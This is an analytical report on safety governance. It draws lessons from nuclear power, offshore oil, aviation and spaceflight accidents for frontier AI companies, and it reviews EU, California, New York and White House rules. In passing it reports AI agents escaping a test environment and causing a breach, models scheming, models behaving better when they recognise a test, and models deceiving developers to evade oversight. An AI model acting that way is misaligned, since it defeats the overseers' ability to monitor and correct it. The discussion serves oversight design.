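Nuclear power, offshore oil, aviation and spaceflight have all had accidents in which, as at OpenAI in 2026, somebody noticed the danger but work continued. Each industry then changed who reviews risk and who can stop work. Some of these arrangements are now decades old, so there is a record of how well they work under pressure.

### Nuclear power

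On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned colleagues that the same sequence could damage a core at full power, and had asked for clear instructions to operators. The manufacturer had not sent those instructions by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

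The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended that each nuclear power company have a separate safety group to evaluate procedures, operations and quality assurance, and report to high-level management. It also recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, because merely following government rules "does not guarantee safety".

The companies that run American nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the same year. INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Evaluation teams that include staff from other plants visit each site, compare what they see with INPO's standards and give the plant a numerical grade. An industry insurer receives the reports, and a poor result can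 raise a company's premiums. If a company doesn't respond, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. The reports stay confidential so that staff will speak frankly.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant shows how INPO's oversight works when a company resists. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a history of the case, which the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO told the company's chief executive in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and a year later gave the plant its lowest grade. INPO raised the grade slightly in October 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators were told that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held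 rubber-band fights there.

INPO had been warning the company for 27 months when the regulator shut the plant down. Managers then blamed the operators, but Pate thought the causes lay in head office. When INPO presented new findings that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised. Pate took the matter to a committee of the company's directors. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, records that Austin resigned in February 1988 after INPO's criticism became public. Peer review had most effect once the regulator had closed the plant and the directors were paying attention.

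Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. INPO reports that accident rates among workers are near all-time lows and that the median plant is available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. But regulation and equipment changed over the same period, so these results can't all be credited to INPO. Emergency shutdowns also rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

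Regulators can fail too. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, NRC inspectors prepared an emergency order in 2001 to close the Davis-Besse nuclear plant and look for corrosion. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances. Workers later found a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research on how Japan's governance system before the Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while formally complying with the rules.

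An AI company could easily copy the internal safety group, since it does the same job as a central risk team. Peer review would be harder. American utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories and had little to lose by showing one another their plants, whereas a visitor from OpenAI would learn valuable secrets at Anthropic. Peer review in AI would probably need its own permanent staff, or staff on loan who agree not to return to competing projects for some time.

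An AI body that kept its grades secret would also leave the public with very little to rely on. People who live near a nuclear plant can't read INPO's reports either, but they can rely on a regulator with its own inspectors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposed compromise in which private auditors check governance and security under public oversight, and public bodies evaluate the most safety-critical models.

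### Offshore oil

On 6 July 1988, the day shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil into the connected pipelines as Piper Alpha burned, because their managers were reluctant to halt production on their own authority.

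Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, recommended in 1990 that operators produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Under British regulations introduced in 1992, an operator must identify what could cause a major accident, show how it controls those hazards, and get the regulator to accept the case before operating. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, whereas under checklist inspection the inspector has to find a violation.

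The United States kept a different system, which had no meaningful federal rules for testing well cement when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* lists the official inquiry's main conclusions, including that the blowout was preventable and that the companies' mistakes revealed systematic failures in risk management. The inquiry, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that the contractor Halliburton prepared cement for the well that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Halliburton's managers let the job continue, apparently without first getting good results.

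The government had adopted many of its safety rules from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which was both the industry's technical expert and its main lobbyist. An industry representative told the commission that API's proposed standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level that almost every company could easily achieve. API had also resisted a proposal to require every company to have a complete safety management system. AI companies that help write the standards for their own audits have a similar conflict of interest.

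The commission's most striking evidence for the European approach is that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so the difference can't come only from the companies or the business. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases, because European countries differ from America in many other ways, and workplace deaths include falls and crane accidents that have little to do with preventing blowouts. Nancy Leveson, a system-safety engineer at MIT, objected in 2011 that nobody had carefully compared safety cases with other approaches. She also warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

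The commission also wanted the oil industry to police itself, to supplement government oversight. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that the commission cited INPO as an example, which was then inspecting 104 reactors every two years. The commission's reason, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, was that the whole industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on "its lowest-performing members". The oil industry created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it inside API, the lobby group.

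The commission described a further problem with contractors. Halliburton had also cemented a well off Australia that blew out in 2009, but investigators declined to criticise the company because the well's operator had overall control and had expected it only to follow instructions. AI companies that pay outside firms to run dangerous tests need contracts that require those firms to stop and report when something looks wrong, even if they have followed their instructions.

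### Safety cases for AI

A safety case for the coding model that could help criminals lock a hospital's records would begin with a claim, for example, that releasing the model to vetted customers will cause no more than one extra successful attack per century. The company would divide this into smaller claims: that staff have identified the ways a gang could use the model, that the filter lets through no more than 1 attack in 60, and that thieves can't steal the model. It would then give evidence for each claim and explain why the evidence supports it.

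A safety case, unlike a folder of test results, explains why the evidence supports its claims. Suppose 180 test attacks on the filter all failed. This supports the claim about the filter only if the testers were as skilled and patient as a real gang. Once the company writes down that assumption, a reviewer can challenge it.

AI researchers took up the idea of safety cases in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included it in their frameworks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposed that all safety frameworks incorporate safety cases, with each helping to improve the other. It noted that no frontier company had yet published a safety case. Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, which METR reviewed later that year, came close to being one.

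In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of its method. The three come from safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases over decades. AI researchers usually justify using safety cases by citing their record in nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is relevant only if the researchers use the techniques that produced it.

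Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers begin a traditional safety case when they start designing a system and continue it until they retire the system. An AI company typically begins its safety case with a finished model and argues that its staff have found nothing too dangerous in it. In aerospace, Feakins and colleagues write, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For the coding model, engineers making a traditional case would start by asking whether the company needed to include so much hacking material in the training data.

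Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the reasoning. One published sketch claims that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, then presents evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim. Another paper suggests that a company's organisation and culture matter mainly for the safety of less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite is more plausible, because people understand powerful models poorly and so depend more on the organisation around them.

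This criticism is persuasive about how companies should build safety cases, but it doesn't solve the hardest technical problem, which is getting reliable evidence of how a model will behave. Feakins and colleagues' example of reducing a risk is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. These rates come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Starting the safety case earlier would give the company more evidence, but some of it would have the same flaw. Feakins and colleagues also accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work well for AI, and that AI lacks the established standards from which engineers elsewhere derive detailed safety requirements. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), which considers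 the use of AI in nuclear facilities, similarly expects that traditional safety cases will struggle to provide the certainty those facilities need.

Even in industries that have long used it, a safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believed. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and left about 40% of the hazards open. People had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

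Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing safety cases will distort how AI companies think, and would rather they focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Some AI researchers have proposed that a company also ask a separate team to write the strongest case that its model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected such "risk cases", but they also note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weak evidence against using both. For an AI company under pressure to release a model, a second team is a cheap way to guard against the bias that Leveson described.

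### Aviation

Airlines manage risk through a safety management system with four parts. A senior executive is accountable for a written safety policy, staff identify and reduce hazards, the company checks that its safeguards work, and it trains people and shares what it learns. American regulators have required large airlines to have one since 2018, and extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers in 2024. An AI company's safety framework includes much of the same content, but usually has less on checking routine operations or learning from small mistakes.

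Aviation's system for sharing small mistakes began after a crash in December 1974. A TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system and asked NASA to run it, because pilots might not admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

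The Deepwater Horizon commission praised aviation's safety record. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, so the accident rate per flight fell by a factor of roughly 30 or more. Better engines and navigation explain much of this drop, and much of it came before the reporting system existed, so the record is weak evidence for any one governance arrangement.

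Frontier AI companies could create a similar channel quite cheaply. If one had existed in May 2026, staff who saw agents escape a test at one company could have warned the others that summer. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into Washington, while perhaps a few dozen people work on a particular unreleased model, so a description of what the model did might identify the reporter. The protection offered to reporters would also have to change. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to suspend, but AI employees mostly fear their employers, so the companies themselves would have to accept limits on punishing people who report.

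#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. In 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission called an earlier form of this arrangement a good example of industry and government "sharing" experts. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people.

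Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it repeatedly. The pilots' manual did not mention it. Safety guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation in four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA, and some of the employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew about it.

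These employees had two loyalties, and in a 2016 Boeing survey cited by the committee, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's own judgement also failed. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying with new instructions to pilots, and the second crash came about three months later.

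Delegation failed here even though the law was strict, the regulator was experienced and the technology was far better understood than a frontier AI model. AI companies' staff already run most of the tests that governments and outside reviewers rely on, so the committee's findings suggest giving reviewers the raw results, including those the company thinks unimportant. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who fills the delegated posts and by penalising managers who interfere with the people in them. An AI company could similarly have a board committee, rather than the head of research, appoint the staff who assess models and approve any decision to dismiss them.

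### Spaceflight

NASA lost two space shuttles, 17 years apart, each time after it had come to accept a known fault. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from leaking out of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to the seals, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it and concluded there was still a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again. When the damage grew worse on later flights, they studied it again and accepted more of it.

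On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because cold weather could stiffen their seals. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers conferred in private and reversed the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not heard about the engineers' original advice.

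The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules and thought they were behaving responsibly. Each decision looked reasonable next to the previous one, and nobody compared the latest damage with the original design.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches. It eventually lost 2 in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. An AI company's board should therefore ask for estimates from the people closest to the tests, as well as management's single figure.

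The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier missions with usable photographs. NASA had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked three times for images of the damaged wing in orbit, but managers never obtained them. The board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam, and described pressure to meet a 2004 deadline for the International Space Station.

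The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would own the technical requirements and decide on every request to depart from them. It would have its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of the models was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, SUBSAFE divides power between three groups. Managers responsible for cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority checks compliance. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years outside combat. It created SUBSAFE after the USS Thresher sank in 1963, and has not lost a submarine certified under the programme.

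NASA created its technical authority but soon moved most of it into the engineering departments of its field centres, which are closer to the work but less independent of it. The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted against launching Discovery because more foam might come off. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, and the flight succeeded. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged.

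The launch's success does not show that Griffin was right, since most flights before Challenger and Columbia had succeeded too. But the process was much better than in 1986, because the objection reached the person making the decision, he had to reject it openly, and there was a plan in case he was wrong.

An AI company could set up such an authority without new science. Its engineers would control rules such as "no hacking test runs without monitoring", and project teams would have to ask them for any exception. They would judge each request against the original rule rather than the last exception. The authority is meant to catch cases like OpenAI's 2026 tests, which ran without the company's reasoning monitors. It would need to control its own budget and promotions, or its engineers would soon depend on the project leaders whose requests they were supposed to refuse.

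### How far the comparison holds

The organisational failures in these industries did not depend on the technology, so AI companies can learn from them. In each case below, somebody had the relevant information before the accident.

| Accident | What somebody knew | Why the work continued |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A valve had stuck open at a similar plant | The manufacturer had not passed on the warning |
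| Challenger, 1986 | Cold could stiffen the seals | Contractor managers reversed their engineers' advice |
| Columbia, 2003 | Foam had struck the wing | Managers did not obtain the images engineers wanted |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | The cement had failed laboratory tests | Managers went ahead without good test results |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | A test pilot had responded far too slowly | Boeing did not tell the regulator |

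People at AI companies can lose track of a warning or give in to a deadline, just as people in other high-hazard industries can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on the safety tradition of those industries when it recommends that auditors look beyond a company's written policies and ask whether it has a culture of actively looking for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident.

The table is biased towards disasters because those are what inquiries study. Organisations that never had an accident probably also ignored warnings, many of which were false alarms, so the table can't show how often a lost warning leads to disaster. In the cases it covers, the information already existed, so better information would not have been enough.

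Critics of comparing AI with these industries point out that AI has no long record of accidents and no settled science. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments may act too early and entrench measures that don't work, or wait too long. The difference is serious, but the older industries have less direct evidence about disasters than people often suppose. Engineers would need about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that an aircraft meets the limit of one such failure per billion hours.

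Engineers in other high-hazard industries estimate risk by combining the failure rates of parts with an understanding of how the parts interact. AI researchers can't yet do this, because nobody can divide a model into parts with known failure rates. But they can copy the practice of counting near misses. Every escape from a test environment and every missed alert provides useful data if staff record it and companies share it.

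Another objection is that an AI model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it recognises a test. But a reactor's operators also know when an inspector is watching, and INPO raised Peach Bottom's grade five months before the regulator closed the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. Nuclear inspectors can respond by arriving unannounced at night and listening to informants. AI companies can similarly monitor models in ordinary use. This helps less with a model that is deliberately waiting for a rare opportunity to misbehave, since it might behave well for months.

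AI development is also much faster. A reactor can run for 60 years, and British offshore operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years. A frontier company may release several models in one year, so it can't write a long safety case from scratch for each. It could keep one case up to date and have reviewers concentrate on what has changed. But NASA got into trouble through small changes that each looked acceptable, so reviewers would also have to re-examine the whole case periodically.

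The most important difference is that no strong regulator backs an AI company's internal bodies. Bengio and colleagues report that most AI risk management is still voluntary. INPO could persuade plant owners partly because the NRC could close their plants, and a British safety case matters partly because the regulator can reject it. An AI company that copies INPO, the safety case or NASA's technical authority gets the internal procedure without the threat of closure or rejection. The procedure may still work as long as the company's leaders want it to, as the Navy's programme did without an outside regulator. But the Navy had no competitors, and it began the programme just after losing 129 people on the Thresher.

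## What laws and public pledges require inside the company

The law so far requires very few review bodies inside AI companies, and a chief executive can dissolve any that the company set up voluntarily. The European Union has the most detailed rules on who should do what inside an AI company, but they are in a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with a binding law. California requires large developers to publish their own governance arrangements and follow them, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes further than either state on auditors and board committees but has no penalty for breaking it.

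### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the public or the economy. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify who inside a company should do this work, but the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice does. The European AI Office published the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate compliance, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices".

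Companies that sign the chapter must assign four responsibilities, which resemble the three lines model with the board added.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
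| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The last column is a safe harbour, so a company that follows it can presume that it has met this part of the code, but it may choose another arrangement that suits its structure. The rule that one executive must be separate from research and products is probably the most demanding. Jared Kaplan, for example, could not have filled that role while he was Anthropic's chief science officer, though Anthropic could have complied by giving it to someone else. Latham & Watkins warned that the code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility.

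Senior leaders must also ensure that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code also covers risk culture and lists possible signs of a healthy one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that staff actually use, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities. These are examples, so a company can leave some of them out.

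According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, signatories base their choices about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The full text, in the institute's *AI Act Documents*, also requires a company to settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and to explain how and why it makes any later changes. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. Directors could find this estimate especially useful for knowing roughly when stronger safeguards have to be ready.

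Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show the European Commission by other means that it does.

The Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory without a board risk committee is not automatically liable to one, but it has given up its easiest way to prove that it complies.

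Enforcement also depends on enough people who can judge the evidence. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. A smaller unit would probably have time to check that companies had written the right documents, but not whether their employees followed them.

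### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses outside evaluators and the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow the rules. The law does not require a board committee, a risk officer or an audit team.

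SB 53 gets its force from requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company writes that a committee must approve every release and then skips the committee, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework. A company that promises only to review releases "as appropriate" runs much less risk of a penalty, so the law encourages companies to make vague promises as well as to keep the ones they make. A company can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

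SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that such a model will evade oversight. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

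Companies must also report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days. Most kinds of incident on the law's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without such harm, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, which began in a hacking test.

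The whistleblower rules are the law's most concrete requirements for internal governance. A large developer must provide an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not share it with that person.

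This could have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poorly monitored tests, because a report through the channel would also have had to reach the directors. But three months is a long time when an attack can develop in days. The channel is also open only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so a software engineer who notices the same problem may have no right to use it.

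### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the ban with disclosure duties similar to California's. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

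A company that complies with SB 53 should need few internal changes, but it will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It therefore needs someone on duty with the authority to decide what counts as an incident. A short deadline has no effect until someone recognizes the incident, and OpenAI's staff took about six weeks to connect the first signs of trouble in May 2026 with a security incident.

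The Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. A permanent office could learn more about how these companies work than an attorney general who gets involved only after a suspected breach. The Act has no whistleblower channel of its own.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of controls and audits, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

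- **Controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board.** It oversees the other three and receives their reports.

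The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three steps due by 31 December 2026: forming the internal team, hiring the auditor and announcing a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

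The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will check. No one has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026).

#### The case for the accord

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, although it leaves questions open. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, says the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario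 Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it "a start".

The accord's contents are a better reason to support it than these endorsements. Its signatories have promised a checking team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, none of which SB 53 requires. Meta, which rejected the EU code, has accepted all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. American nuclear companies did something similar through INPO.

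#### The case against it

The accord creates no regulatory requirements and, unlike INPO, has no regulator to back it up. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later.

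The accord also lacks an agreed standard for audits. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and an assessor might check controls that it helped to design. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter rules about who may audit. But her description is accurate, and Homewood and colleagues raised similar worries about conflicts of interest.

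Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already adopted or committed to some of the promised measures. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, already had board safety committees and outside evaluators. The accord will change little at these companies unless the new auditors can examine more than the old evaluators could, or report to directors who previously heard only from management.

Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. But lawsuits are slow, and courts have not settled how existing law applies to the actions of AI agents.

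The accord could become a draft for legislation, because the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". It could also give politicians a reason to delay regulation. When the companies signed it, Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked.

### Where a company could comply on paper

The table compares the main duties. The penalties in the EU column come from the AI Act, which the code helps companies to obey.

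| Duty | EU code | California | New York, from 2027 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | A committee or other independent body oversees risk | No required committee; directors see whistleblower reports | No required committee | An independent committee receives reports |
| Managers | Named risk owners, and a separate executive to support and monitor them | The company describes its own arrangements | As in California | An internal team checks the controls |
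| Audit | Internal assurance, and outside assurance as appropriate | The company describes how it uses outside evaluators | As in California | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Staff warnings | Open communication and no retaliation, as signs of a healthy culture | An anonymous channel | No separate channel | Nothing specific |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new oversight office | None |
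| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, which equals the maximum penalty for 1,500 violations in California. A fine of $1 million would cost that company about ten minutes' revenue. The state laws are therefore more likely to influence such a company through publicity, or through directors who don't want to be responsible for breaking the law, than through fines.

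Suppose the company with the coding model wants to satisfy all four instruments with as little change as possible. It copies much of its framework from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, and has sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. It puts its head of safety in charge of support and monitoring as the responsible executive, and renames an existing team. It then hires a firm to confirm that its monitoring software is running. Three directors meet for an hour in January.

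Suppose an AI company's research lead wants to release a model after 60 clean tests of its filter, although the company's own limit requires about 180. The head of safety objects, but the chief executive overrules her. The outside auditor won't notice, because its contract covers only the monitoring software. California and New York can act only if the company has broken a promise in its published framework or made misleading statements about the risk.

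The European Commission has a better chance of catching the problem. Signatories must state their criteria for acceptable risk, go ahead with a model only if it meets them, and report to the AI Office on how they assessed the risk. But each company writes its own criteria, and officials may not study the report until the model is already on sale.

The company could make the rule much harder to evade by adding one sentence to its framework that bars the release of any model until the evidence meets the stated limit, unless the board committee approves an exception in writing. The February release would then break the law in both states, and an auditor would know which record to ask for. The six signatories could include a similar rule in the minimum standards they have promised for 31 January.

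## How outside assessors score the companies

California and New York can punish a company for breaking the promises in its safety framework, but their laws achieve little if the company promises little there. Two non-profits rate the companies. SaferAI scores their frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute also looks at how they behave.

### SaferAI's criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies that had published a framework as they promised to at the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' proposals for AI developers. Three people worked on both papers, so SaferAI is measuring companies against its own account of good practice.

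A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework never mentions, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment and 75% or more for thorough treatment. It scores higher if it writes that it "will" do something than if it writes that it "may". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%. Cohere's score is low partly because its framework, as METR notes, emphasises risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophes.

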